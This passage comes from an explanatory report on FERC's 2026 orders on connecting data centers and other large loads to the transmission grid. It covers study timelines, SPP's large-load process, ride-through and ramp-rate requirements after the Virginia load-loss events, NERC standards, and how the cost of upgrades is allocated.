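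LaCerte's warning combines two powers with different levels of legal support. If FERC makes a final finding against a tariff, Section 206 clearly allows it to write the replacement. Whether FERC may regulate more of a data center's connection depends on the Federal Power Act and the courts, and an operator's poor proposal would not expand that authority.

Chang took a more cautious view of the same orders, saying FERC was launching an inquiry and asking for regional input. She hoped FERC's decision not to pursue the broader claim would reassure state regulators, and invited them to tell FERC if they thought even the preliminary findings went too far.

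She also had doubts about some of the reforms. She called the new kinds of transmission service "a fundamental paradigm shift" from the model the industry has used for three decades, and wanted evidence on whether running the grid closer to its limits would create reliability risks. She was open to hearing that the services might cause problems in some regions. So although she supported the orders, she may not vote for every tariff that comes out of them.

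Commissioner Lindsay See emphasized the states' role the most. She quoted the Act's statement that federal regulation extends only to matters the states do not regulate, and wrote that FERC meant to support state efforts, "not override them". She asked state regulators what cost data they still lacked. Her other main concern was affordability, and she wanted transmission providers to seriously consider equipment that increases the capacity of existing lines before they build new ones.

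Rosner described the orders as the start of a dialogue. He grouped the reforms under consumer protection, reliability, transparency and innovation. He also urged the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the grid, to finish the first phase of its separate work on large computing loads by the end of 2026.

### Reactions from outside FERC

In a June 18 statement, NARUC (2026), the national association of state utility regulators, thanked the commissioners for recognizing the states' role and promised more substantive comments once its members had studied the orders. NARUC had previously warned FERC that federal regulation of data center connections would interfere with the states' power to set retail rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026).

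Mark Christie, a Republican former chairman of FERC, had opposed the DOE proposal for similar reasons. He told Bloomberg Law that he was pleased FERC had issued individual orders instead of "the very flawed regulation" from the Energy Department. Because he had criticized the federal claim, his approval is better evidence that FERC stayed within familiar limits than praise from companies that stood to benefit.

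Larry Gasteiger, executive director of the transmission trade group WIRES, welcomed the show cause process, telling Bloomberg Law that it avoids the delays of a long rulemaking. The advocacy group Power for Tomorrow argued that the six markets differ so much that one docket for all of them "would obscure more than it reveals".

Data center companies had mainly asked for speed. Oracle told FERC that getting enough energy was among its most significant and widespread causes of delay in siting US data centers, and Microsoft raised concerns about how long studies take. Google and the data center developer Crusoe wanted nationwide rules modeled on SPP's fast studies of power plants that serve large loads. FERC told the other regions to consider something similar but let them design it themselves, so these companies got much of what they wanted, but not uniform rules. The Utilize Coalition's *Industry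 Leaders Commend FERC for Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) was wholly favorable. The coalition's backers include companies that provide flexible demand, which the orders would make more valuable.

The Illinois attorney general and others told FERC that other retail customers might subsidize upgrades for data centers. FERC wrote that it shared the concern but could address only transmission rates. Much of the dispute will therefore go before state commissions. The National Association of Counties' *FERC orders regional grid operators to reform rules* advised members to ask their state regulators how the changes could affect energy prices.

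*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC didn't go as far as the Trump administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash".

### Could the orders be challenged in court?

A challenge to the June orders themselves would be difficult from the start because courts generally review an agency's final decisions and, as Foley & Lardner point out, the orders changed no tariff. A grid operator that has only had to explain itself would also struggle to show that FERC had harmed it. The requests for rehearing of the PJM order could lead to an appeal, but a court could still find that the case is not ready for review.

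Lawsuits are more likely to come after FERC rules on the operators' proposals. Matthew Christiansen, an energy lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, told Bloomberg Law that he saw no intrusion on state authority in the June orders and expected legal questions to arise from the operators' solutions. A state might object, for example, if a tariff effectively dictated the terms of a data center's retail contract.

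FERC would face a harder legal test if it rejected a proposal and wrote the tariff itself. It would have to defend both its evidence that the old tariff was unlawful and its view of where federal authority ends. After *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so judges would interpret the Federal Power Act themselves.

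## How would a large load's request be studied faster?

In the June orders, FERC suggested that grid operators and transmission owners finish studying a large load's request within 60 to 90 days, under written procedures that discourage requests for projects unlikely to go ahead. The applicant would then know which upgrades the grid needs, roughly what they will cost and how long they will take to build. SPP's process for large loads is the closest model already in use.

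### Who counts as a large load?

The definition matters because it would bring extra fees and technical requirements as well as a faster study. FERC suggested one with five elements in the PJM order:

- The customer is new, and it is a commercial or industrial business. A housing development doesn't qualify, however large.
- It occupies a single site, which may have several connections to the grid. A developer therefore can't escape the definition by dividing one campus into four 40 MW connections.
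- Its peak demand is 50 MW or more.
- It connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts (kV). Customers on lower-voltage lines stay under the ordinary rules.
- It is not part of a co-location arrangement with a power plant. FERC deals with those separately.

FERC did not say whether an existing data center that doubles in size counts as a new customer. It also did not say whether the 50 MW refers to demand on opening day or at full build-out, although PJM's transmission owners had told it that many data centers initially use far less power than they eventually will.

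FERC did not adopt the 20 MW threshold in the DOE proposal, although some accounts of the June orders say that they cover loads above that size. Most of the commenters FERC cited on size preferred a higher threshold. State agencies in Nebraska and New Mexico proposed 50 MW, while the utility DTE and the transmission company ITC recommended between 50 and 100 MW. The Illinois attorney general supported either 20 or 50 MW.

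FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) sets out the two thresholds in SPP's tariff. A commercial or industrial load counts as large if it is at least 50 MW and connects above 69 kV, or if it is at least 10 MW and connects at 69 kV or below. Unlike FERC's suggestion, the SPP test expressly covers both new loads and increases at existing sites. It excludes grid batteries.

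SPP chose 50 MW after consulting a NERC survey whose participants treated anything above that size as large. It added the lower threshold because 69 kV lines are common in the eastern part of its network, and the same load can affect the grid differently at different voltages.

The three definitions can lead to different results for the same new customer. The examples below assume each line is part of the transmission system.

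| New industrial customer | DOE proposal | FERC's suggestion | SPP's tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW on a 69 kV line | No | No | Yes |
| 30 MW on a 138 kV line | Yes | No | No |
| 60 MW on a 69 kV line | Yes | No | Yes |
| 60 MW on a 138 kV line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FERC told PJM to base its thresholds on the characteristics of its own network, so regions may well end up with different thresholds. They can also set a higher threshold for a special process. *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (Howland, 2026) describes a 120-day study that MISO would offer to loads above 200 MW together with new generation in the same local zone, generally a single state.

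Utilities also set their own cutoffs. In December 2025, Delmarva Power proposed a new class of retail service for customers whose monthly peak is at least 25 MW, with a special application process for those expecting 50 MW or more. A developer may therefore count as a large customer at its utility but not at the grid operator.

### From application to report

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW data center in PJM's region and the local utility will supply it. The utility is the Eligible Customer, so it makes the request. Under the process FERC outlined, the utility could apply on any day of the year. Currently, a request for a new service agreement may have to wait until PJM's next study cycle opens.

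The utility would pay a non-refundable application fee, though FERC did not specify the amount, and supply technical data about the data center. Planners can predict a town's demand fairly well from the weather and the time of day, but some data centers can change their consumption within seconds, and planners need to know this before they model the connection.

The utility would also have to tell PJM about any "substantially similar" request already pending for the same customer. FERC pointed to a comparable rule that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, proposed in March 2026. Such a rule depends on the developer's honesty, because a utility in Ohio can't easily find out what its customer has requested in Virginia.

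To stay in the process, the utility would have to meet readiness requirements that get stricter with each phase. FERC described them as "meaningful milestones and/or financial commitments" and left the details to the operators. A developer might have to show early on that it controls the land, for example, and put up more money before the last phase. Commissioner Rosner recommended using the same evidence of site control to decide which projects belong in demand forecasts.

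If requirements start low and rise, a developer can get a first answer cheaply, but holding places at several utilities for long becomes expensive. This would deter small speculators more than large technology companies, which can afford the expense.

Engineers then test the request on a computer model of the grid. In a power-flow study, they add the 300 MW and check whether any line would overheat or any voltage would fall too low, including when another line is out of service. In a short-circuit study, they check that circuit breakers could still interrupt the current from a fault.

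FERC worried that these ordinary studies may not capture all of a data center's effects on the grid. PJM had acknowledged that a high concentration of large loads can disproportionately affect reliability, including by causing swings in voltage and frequency, unless operators take precautions. FERC therefore asked whether PJM's tariff should require additional studies, and noted that electromagnetic transient studies may help. These simulate the grid over tiny fractions of a second, so they can show how a data center's electronics would react to a disturbance.

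FERC also wants planners to consider a customer's willingness to limit its use of the grid, since that can reduce the upgrades the customer needs.

The process ends with a report to the utility. It lists the equipment that would serve only this customer (called "direct assignment facilities" in tariffs) and the network upgrades needed on the shared grid. It also gives a good-faith estimate of their cost and construction time. The estimate is not binding, so the developer has to decide whether to go ahead knowing the figures may change.

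In PJM, the transmission owners would probably keep doing much of this work. Those that already have suitable procedures may only need to put them in the tariff.

### How speculative requests slow everyone else

Developers often approach several utilities about one project and then choose the place where they can connect soonest and most cheaply. Rosner wrote that current rules give them an incentive to "shop around." A 300 MW data center proposed to three utilities can appear as 900 MW of requests.

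Each of those requests takes up engineers' time and can distort the next study. If planners assume that an earlier applicant will use the spare capacity on a line, they may tell the next applicant that the line needs an upgrade. If the earlier applicant then drops out, the planners have to redo the study or risk building an unnecessary upgrade. Commenters warned FERC about such delays and inaccurate results.

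According to a 2025 SPP presentation, customers signed service agreements for 41 percent of the large load they asked to connect in 2021 and 2022, or about 7,400 of 18,100 MW. The shares for 2023 and 2024 were much lower, but SPP's figures for those years were incomplete.

Some of the remaining 59 percent may have been serious projects whose developers gave up waiting to be studied and connected. According to the January order, SPP told FERC that yearly requests from loads above 100 MW had fallen from nearly 11 GW in 2022 to about 6 GW in 2024, possibly in part because it could not study and connect them quickly enough.

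Slow studies probably also encourage duplicate requests, because a developer that doesn't know which utility will answer first has good reason to apply to several. A reliable deadline might therefore reduce speculative applications even without higher fees.

### What the 60 to 90 days cover

FERC took the range from comments on the DOE proposal. Supporters of 60 days included the power producers Constellation and EDF Power. Others, including PJM and SPP, cited the 90 days in SPP's process or otherwise supported 90 days. The one-year joint review that PJM proposed in November is far longer.

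It is not entirely clear when the period would start. In one passage of the PJM order, FERC counted it from the day the operator receives the request, but in another it wrote that the study process should take no more than 60 to 90 calendar days. The difference could add weeks if an application arrives with data missing. Operators will probably prefer to start counting when the application is complete, as SPP does.

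The deadline applies only to the study and its report. Afterwards, the utility and the operator have to complete the service agreement. The developer needs a substation, and the transmission owner has to build any network upgrades. If the region is short of electricity, someone also has to build power plants, which the study does not provide for.

These later steps usually take much longer than the study. Two coalitions that promote grid technology told FERC that a new large load may take only one to two years to build. FERC noted that such customers often want to connect sooner than a traditional upgrade can be finished. If a study takes nine months and the upgrade that follows takes four years, cutting the study to three months would reduce the total wait from 57 months to 51.

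A faster study helps more if no upgrade is needed, because the data center can then connect as soon as its own equipment is ready. A quick answer also helps a developer abandon a poor site before spending much money on it. "Large loads want answers now," said Casey Cathey, SPP's vice president for engineering, in *Southwest Power Pool board approves accelerated pathway for large load connection* (2025).

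### Getting more out of existing lines

A faster study does little for a developer if the answer is always a new transmission line. FERC therefore wants planners to consider what it calls alternative transmission technologies, also known as grid-enhancing technologies. Most of them let the existing network carry more power. Three examples from its list show how they work:

- Dynamic line ratings: A line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags. Operators traditionally set a fixed limit that assumes unfavorable weather. With a dynamic rating, they raise the limit when wind or cool air carries away more heat.
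- Advanced conductors: The transmission owner replaces the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more current and sag less when hot.
- Power flow control: Electricity divides among all the available paths, so one line can reach its limit while a parallel line has room to spare. Power flow control devices push some of the current onto the emptier line.

The list also includes equipment that steadies the voltage, switching lines in or out to reroute power, and raising towers so sagging wires stay a safe distance from the ground.

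The two technology coalitions told FERC that such measures can often add capacity to existing lines within one to three years. They can also cost less than traditional upgrades. Commissioner See wrote that spreading upgrade costs among transmission customers works for ratepayers only as long as FERC stays committed to technologies that keep the costs down.

FERC provisionally found PJM's tariff unlawful partly because it does not clearly require planners to evaluate these options. FERC suggested that planners evaluate them in every study, whether or not the applicant asks. If planners choose a traditional upgrade instead, they would have to show in their report that the alternatives would not solve the problem, or would be neither cheaper nor faster.

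FERC added that it was "not mandating the use" of the technologies. A transmission owner could still build a new line if it explained why. The applicant could then dispute the owner's specific reasons, which it couldn't do if the owner never looked at the alternatives.

Commissioner Chang cited some results in her statement on the PJM order. In San Jose, California, the utility PG&E reported that power flow control devices allowed existing lines to provide another 100 MW of firm delivery at a congested substation. That is enough for two of the smallest customers under FERC's suggested definition, or a third of the 300 MW data center in the example above. The utility Alliant Energy and the transmission company ATC saved customers about $24 million in a year by switching lines to relieve congestion, though this shows that switching lowered operating costs, not that it made room for new customers.

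The technologies don't suit every request. Dynamic ratings help least on hot, still afternoons, when demand is often highest, so a data center that wants firm service at all hours may still need an upgrade. One that can reduce its use on those afternoons could benefit more. Advanced conductors don't depend on the weather in this way, but the owner has to take the line out of service or work around it while crews replace the wires.

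Some analysts think the operators have paid too little attention to these options. In October, Trabish (2026) reported in *Power system plans to meet large-load demand miss near-term solutions* that regional planners were concentrating on flexible access to existing transmission, while critics argued that advanced technologies could make room for large loads quickly and at reasonable cost. But evaluating the technologies in every study gives planners more work within the same 60 to 90 days and requires models that represent the equipment accurately.

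### SPP's process

SPP's board approved its High Impact Large Load process in September 2025. SPP (2025) filed the tariff changes on October 24, the day after the Energy Secretary sent FERC his proposal, and asked for a decision within 75 days. FERC accepted them on January 14, 2026, and they took effect the next day.

A utility in SPP that wants to serve a new load already has to go through one of two studies. Which one applies depends on whether the utility has enough power plants lined up to meet its forecast demand. For a large load, SPP added up to three more, as FERC describes:

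| Additional study | Who does it | When it is needed | Payment in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery point study | SPP | For every large load | $10,000 fee and $100,000 deposit |
| Electromagnetic transient study | SPP | If the delivery point study reveals weaknesses in the grid | $200,000 deposit |
| Supplemental load connection study | Transmission owner | If the owner considers it necessary | $25,000 deposit |

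SPP first sends the utility a study agreement and a list of the data it needs. The utility normally has 30 calendar days to return the agreement with the fee and the first deposit, or SPP treats the request as withdrawn. Once SPP receives the signed agreement, the data and the deposit, it has 90 calendar days to finish the delivery point study and issue a report. A utility that uses all of its 30 days may wait about four months for the report, and an electromagnetic study could add to that.

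If SPP can't meet the 90-day target, it must notify the utility and the transmission owner and estimate how much more time it needs. The request is not automatically approved. Still, a firm target and a duty to report delays are more than PJM's tariff offers large loads.

SPP advertises "a clear path to interconnection agreements" within 90 days on its website, although the tariff deadline covers only the delivery point study.

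SPP's faster process still includes additional studies, which SPP told FERC are more complex than those for ordinary loads and take significantly more time and resources. Developers get a known timetable and a better chance that the study will catch problems before the data center connects. The same tariff changes created a faster route for power plants that serve a nearby large load and set operating rules for large loads after they connect.

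If a project needs all three studies, the payments come to $335,000. Only the $10,000 application fee is non-refundable. SPP and the transmission owner return any part of the deposits they don't spend. If a study costs more than its deposit, the utility pays the difference.

FERC concluded that the deposits would help discourage speculative requests, but they may not discourage many, because they are small compared with the cost of building a data center. SPP set them to match the estimated cost of the studies, so a 1,000 MW campus pays the same deposits as a 50 MW data center. Anyone using SPP's faster route for power plants has to post $8,000 for each megawatt the plant would deliver to the grid, or $2.4 million for 300 MW. The escalating requirements that FERC suggested in June could go further than SPP's deposits for loads.

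SPP's proposal met little resistance. SPP's main group of transmission owners argued that the proposal did not intrude on state authority because it did not dictate the terms of retail sales. In a statement that FERC published with the January order, Rosner praised SPP's "pragmatic steps" and appealed to transmission providers elsewhere.

The Solar Energy Industries Association supported the process but urged SPP to report regularly on how well it worked. SPP replied that a reporting requirement was unnecessary because it and its members already monitor their services. Regular reports would have made it easier for other regions to check how often SPP meets the 90-day timeline and how many of the projects it studies go ahead.

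FERC had little experience to draw on when it cited SPP's process in June. A study that began the day the rules took effect and used the full 90 days would have ended in mid-April, two months before the orders. The design may also be harder to use in PJM, because SPP does the main study itself, whereas PJM would need dozens of transmission owners to meet the same deadline.

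## What would a data center have to do once it is connected?

In the PJM order, FERC also provisionally found PJM's tariff unlawful because it lacks operating requirements for large loads after they connect. FERC's examples of such requirements include hourly forecasts, live data, equipment for remote disconnection, limits on sudden changes in demand, and rules for staying connected through brief disturbances. FERC left the specific numbers to PJM. SPP has already set some, including a limit of 20 MW per minute on how fast a large load may raise or lower its demand.

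### Why data centers drop off the grid together

When lightning or broken equipment causes a short circuit on a transmission line, voltage falls across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the fault, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Lights in houses flicker, but computers and their cooling equipment are more sensitive. Data centers therefore have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch them to batteries or a flywheel as soon as the voltage dips. This protects the computers but removes the data center's demand from the grid, and every other data center affected by the dip may switch over at the same moment.

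NERC's *Incident Review* describes how this happened in Virginia on July 10, 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment at both ends kept reconnecting the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. The breakers correctly cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during the faults.

Some of the data centers had controls that count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, these controls move the data center to backup power and keep it there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that point and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centers and none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment.

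With that demand gone, power plants were producing more than customers were using, and frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, slightly above the normal 60. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. Neither change threatened the grid. NERC was concerned because planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not of this much demand.

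The problem came from multiple data centers. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), reports that the losses occurred at about 60 points served by 25 to 30 substations and ranged from 2 to 85 MW each. The average was about 25 MW, half of FERC's suggested threshold for a large load. A rule that covers only sites of 50 MW or more could miss part of the risk, although some sites may have had several of these points, which would make those sites larger than the average suggests.

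A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, five weeks after the June orders. A mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centers using 2,970 MW began switching to backup power. The loss of that load raised the voltage, which caused data centers using another 1,099 MW to drop off the grid, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net drop of almost 4 percent. Operators brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the standard allows.

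*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the event as the largest load transfer PJM had experienced. The second wave is especially worrying because it shows that one group of data centers can cause another to disconnect from the grid, a risk that a study testing each site separately would not reveal.

Data centers can also disturb the grid while operating normally. The chips training an AI model often work in step, so their power use rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC reported significant oscillations that occur within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

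### NERC's warnings and new standards

NERC's mandatory standards apply to the companies that run the grid and its power plants. They do not yet apply to data centers. In NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), published in March, a working group called the existing standards "inadequate to address the risks posed by emerging large loads". It identified several gaps:

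- No standard limits how quickly a large load may change its demand.
- Generators have an enforceable duty to stay connected through certain disturbances, but large loads have none.
- Large loads don't have to give operators their ramp rates, usage patterns or electrical models.
- Operators regularly report the largest loss of generation they could face, but not the largest loss of load.

The missing information can make recovery harder. If 1,000 MW of data centers leaves the grid, the operator may turn down power plants to restore the balance. If the data centers then return without warning, the operator has too little generation.

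On May 4, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions" for transmission owners, planners and operators. These include collecting detailed models from data centers, installing fault recorders and, where possible, testing new facilities at voltages 10 percent above and below normal. Recipients had to report their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for failing to take the actions.

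In July, FERC gave NERC until December 31 to submit a first set of mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) also requires a plan for the next set by March 1, 2027.

NERC narrowed the coverage of its rules while drafting them. In May, its draft registration rules covered sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV. In August, it raised the thresholds and created separate registrations for the owner and the operator of a computational load, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The standards that passed a final industry ballot in October have thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kV, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026).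 A 60 MW data center on a 69 kV line would therefore fall under SPP's rules but not NERC's.

NERC submitted its first set of proposed requirements to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). This set will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve its own rules, which are intended to keep data centers connected during disturbances, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

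### The operating requirements

FERC's first concern is that grid operators may not know in advance how much power large loads will use. PJM's tariff does not require the utility serving a large load to provide an hourly forecast of that load's demand. Without one, PJM may schedule too many or too few power plants. SPP requires hourly forecasts, but its market monitor warned that large loads have little incentive to make them accurate.

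Forecasts can be wrong, so FERC also raised the need for telemetry, which sends the operator real-time measurements of the load's demand. If demand suddenly falls by 300 MW, telemetry helps the operator identify which customer disconnected. FERC wants PJM to specify how it and the transmission customer will keep communication channels open. An operator trying to restore the grid needs to know when a data center plans to reconnect.

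Ordinary telemetry is too slow to capture the fastest changes. A phasor measurement unit takes many precisely timed readings each second, so engineers can detect oscillations and compare events at different places. SPP requires the transmission owner to install this or similar equipment on its side of the connection before service begins. ESIG, a nonprofit organization of grid engineers, argues that monitoring real disturbances in this way is the basis for better models and connection rules.

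Remote disconnection would let PJM cut off a large load when necessary to keep the grid reliable. If a line is about to overheat and a data center does not reduce its demand in time, the operator could disconnect the data center to prevent damage to the line. FERC asked PJM to specify when it could do this, and gave emergencies as an example. SPP requires large loads to give the transmission operator the ability to disconnect them remotely.

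Remote disconnection is useful when the grid is overloaded or short of power. It would not have prevented the Virginia events, in which too much demand dropped off the grid at once. Instantly disconnecting a 300 MW data center would create a smaller imbalance of the same kind.

Ride-through rules address the Virginia problem by specifying how severe a disturbance a data center must tolerate, and for how long, without disconnecting from the grid. For example, a data center might have to change the settings on its backup system so that three brief voltage dips no longer trigger a disconnection lasting hours. SPP's ride-through requirements cover voltage and frequency. SPP keeps them in a document outside its tariff and plans to update them as NERC or FERC develops more specific rules.

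FERC also raised the possibility of controls that automatically cap how much power a customer draws, mainly for customers that accept limits on their use in return for earlier service. Suppose a data center is allowed to use only 200 MW when a line is congested but has equipment that could use 300 MW. Automatic controls would keep it from exceeding 200 MW even if its staff made a mistake. SPP more generally prohibits large loads from taking power from the grid without appropriate transmission service.

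### What 20 MW per minute means

Under SPP's limit, a 300 MW data center would need 15 minutes to go from zero to full demand and another 15 to shut down. A 1,000 MW campus would need 50 minutes in each direction. SPP can direct a load to change its demand at a different rate.

The limit gives power plants time to adjust, which is especially useful after a disturbance. If a data center on backup power reconnects gradually, the grid operator can increase generation to match. After the 2024 event, NERC recommended that agreements with large loads include ramp rates for reconnecting.

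An operator can schedule a slow startup fairly easily, but an AI training run may cause much faster changes. If the chips paused and a data center's demand fell by 100 MW in two seconds, the rate would be 3,000 MW per minute, or 150 times SPP's limit of 20 MW per minute. That limit allows a change of only about 0.7 MW in two seconds.

To comply during training, a data center would have to keep most of these swings from reaching the grid. It could charge batteries when the chips pause and discharge them when computing resumes. Software could also stagger the work or keep the chips busy during pauses, though this would waste some electricity.

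The rule's strictness depends on how SPP measures the rate, and FERC's order approving the rule does not specify a measurement interval. If SPP compared demand only at the start and end of each minute, a load could fall by 100 MW and recover within that minute without appearing to break the limit. The phasor measurement units would at least record such swings.

The limit also applies to each large load separately, so ten data centers could together raise their demand by 200 MW per minute and all still comply. The operator would still need good forecasts to anticipate such an increase.

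### Who is bound, and who pays?

In the PJM order, FERC placed these duties on the transmission customer, usually the utility. An Eligible Customer becomes a transmission customer once it has a service agreement, so the operating duties begin only after the study ends.

FERC wants PJM to put the terms, including the equipment, data and remote disconnection requirements, in a standard service agreement. FERC worried that PJM might otherwise be unable to enforce them. If a data center changed its demand too quickly, PJM would enforce the agreement against the utility. The utility would need a matching term in its contract with the data center, or it would be responsible for behavior it could not control.

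The same chain determines who pays. FERC suggested charging transmission customers for the monitoring and remote-disconnection equipment. SPP already makes them pay for phasor measurement units. A utility will probably try to recover the cost from the data center through state-regulated retail rates. The data center would normally buy any batteries or new controls it needs on its own side of the connection.

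NERC plans to register the owners and operators of computational loads, which would make them directly responsible for complying with its standards once FERC approves the rules. The standards would also apply in the parts of Texas that the June orders do not cover.

### Objections to the rules

All seven parties that FERC listed as commenting on SPP's proposal generally supported it, and none was a data center operator. FERC found the operating rules reasonable because they would give SPP better data and real-time safeguards.

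The main conflict over ride-through is between protecting the computers and protecting the grid. Data center owners set their controls to avoid equipment outages, so for them the cautious choice is to switch to backup power early. After the July 2026 event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the grid had cleared the fault normally. "They should not disconnect from the grid," he said.

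PJM has faced this problem before with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants. In its May alert, NERC asked transmission owners to seek better ride-through from data centers only to the extent that their equipment allows.

Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, disputes the concern that strict rules could delay construction, citing Texas, where the first facilities built to the state's new standard are about to come online. But Cooper runs ON.energy, a vendor that stands to gain from such rules, and a few early projects cannot show how the standard affects the whole market.

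With remote disconnection, an outside operator could decide when a data center loses grid power. Backup batteries are designed to last only until the grid recovers or a generator starts, so a site without enough generation would have to stop work. Clear limits on when PJM may disconnect a site would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

Existing data centers may be the hardest to cover. Neither SPP's rules nor FERC's suggested definition covers existing sites that are not expanding. SPP's market monitor wanted the requirements to apply to existing sites immediately, or at least wanted a reasonable plan to cover them soon. The data centers that dropped off the grid in July were already operating, so rules for new customers alone would not have prevented the event.

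MISO also narrowed its plans after feedback from stakeholders it did not name, and limited its full standards to new data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that this could exempt up to 30 GW of data centers and says the risk could be 20 times that of a 1.5 GW event in Virginia. That comparison is an upper limit, since it assumes all 30 GW could disconnect together. A single fault affects voltage most strongly nearby, so the danger depends on how many of those data centers are close to one another and how their backup systems are set.

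## Who would pay for the grid upgrades?

A transmission owner usually recovers the cost of a network upgrade from everyone who uses its lines, even if the data center that prompted the work never opens. In June, FERC left that method in place but proposed that the utility supplying a large load guarantee a minimum payment, so other customers would not have to cover the shortfall if the load turned out smaller than planned. FERC also wants grid operators to publish what upgrades for large loads cost. State consumer advocates object that other customers can pay for a data center's upgrades even when it uses as much power as planned.

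### How an upgrade reaches other customers' bills

A transmission owner's revenue requirement is the annual cost of its network, including maintenance, taxes, depreciation and a return for investors. Many owners recalculate it each year under a formula on file with FERC, so the cost of a new substation enters the rate without a separate rate case. The utilities that take network service in the owner's zone share the total in proportion to their peak demand.

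In a hypothetical zone with 5,000 MW of load and $500 million a year of transmission costs, utilities pay $100,000 per MW a year. The transmission owner builds upgrades for a 300 MW data center, which raises its revenue requirement by $30 million a year, to $530 million. The owner has to recover that amount however much power the data center uses.

| Load that arrives | Rate per MW | Data center's share | Extra cost to existing customers |
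|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | $100,000 | $30 million | None |
| 100 MW | About $103,900 | About $10.4 million | About $19.6 million |
| None | $106,000 | None | $30 million |

Now suppose the data center's utility has guaranteed $30 million a year and only 100 MW of load arrives. The utility pays $10 million in ordinary charges and another $20 million to reach the minimum. The owner subtracts the $20 million from its revenue requirement, and the rate returns to $100,000.

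When the full 300 MW arrives, the rate stays the same only because these upgrades cost as much per megawatt as the existing network. If the upgrades cost $15 million a year, the rate would fall and existing customers would save about $14 million a year. If they cost $60 million a year, existing customers would pay about $28 million more, even though the full load had arrived. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a coalition that promotes new transmission, likewise concludes that added load need not raise other customers' rates, but that the outcome depends on the state of the grid, planning and how costs are divided.

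Timing also affects who pays. The owner may finish the upgrades a year or more before the data center opens, and the data center may then take several years to reach full demand. Until then, other customers cover whatever part of the cost the data center isn't yet paying. In his statement on the June orders, Rosner (2026) wrote that cost recovery agreements could deal with this gap, depending on how the parties structure them.

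### The minimum payment

In the PJM order, FERC provisionally found the tariff unlawful because it lacks a standard cost recovery agreement. PJM, the transmission owner and the Eligible Customer (usually the data center's utility) would sign the agreement. The Eligible Customer would guarantee a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's revenue requirement, payable if it took less transmission service than expected because the data center shrank or never opened.

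FERC would base the minimum on the megawatts of service that the Eligible Customer requests, since planners use that figure to decide which upgrades to build. A utility that requested 300 MW for a customer likely to need 100 MW would therefore pay a minimum based on 300 MW. FERC accepted that other methods may be reasonable, including ones that account for the time between the spending on upgrades and the data center reaching full demand.

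A minimum based on megawatts may not cover the upgrades, however. When the upgrades in the example cost $60 million, ordinary charges on 300 MW come to only about $32 million. But FERC also wrote that the agreements should help make Eligible Customers "ultimately responsible" for the costs of serving them, including network upgrades. An owner could read that as a guarantee of either $32 million or $60 million. The consumer advocates asked FERC to clarify which costs the agreements must cover.

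The guarantee also needs security, such as a bank letter of credit. Developers often hold each campus in a separate company, which may have few other assets if the project fails. FERC wants enough security to cover everything the Eligible Customer could owe. A utility could count security the data center has already posted under a retail contract, so the developer doesn't have to post it twice.

The owner then has to credit any payment against its revenue requirement. Otherwise it could collect the same cost twice, once from the data center's utility and again through the general rate. FERC suggested that owners explain the credits in a separate worksheet with their annual rate filings. The advocates want prompt credits, because customers could pay the higher rate in one year and not receive the credit until a later one.

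### Can the data center sign instead?

Several transmission owners already have contracts in which the data center, rather than its utility, guarantees the payments. FERC declined to find these direct contracts necessary, but it asked for arguments on whether such a contract could replace the agreement with the Eligible Customer if it protected other transmission customers at least as well.

Direct contracts have a practical advantage in states where large customers can choose their electricity supplier. The supplier may be the Eligible Customer there, and the data center could switch suppliers long before the upgrades are paid off. A contract with the data center would stay in place after a switch. A supplier might also hesitate to guarantee years of payments for a customer that can leave.

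FERC found that if a data center guarantees contributions to a transmission owner's federally regulated revenue requirement, the owner should file the contract with FERC, even if state law required the contract. FERC did not call this finding preliminary, as it did most of its conclusions in the order.

### The contract for a data center in Coal City

FERC's *Order Accepting Transmission Security Agreement* (2026) describes one of these contracts in detail. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) signed it with Aligned, a data center developer building a campus in Coal City, Illinois. FERC accepted the contract on February 17, four months before the June orders.

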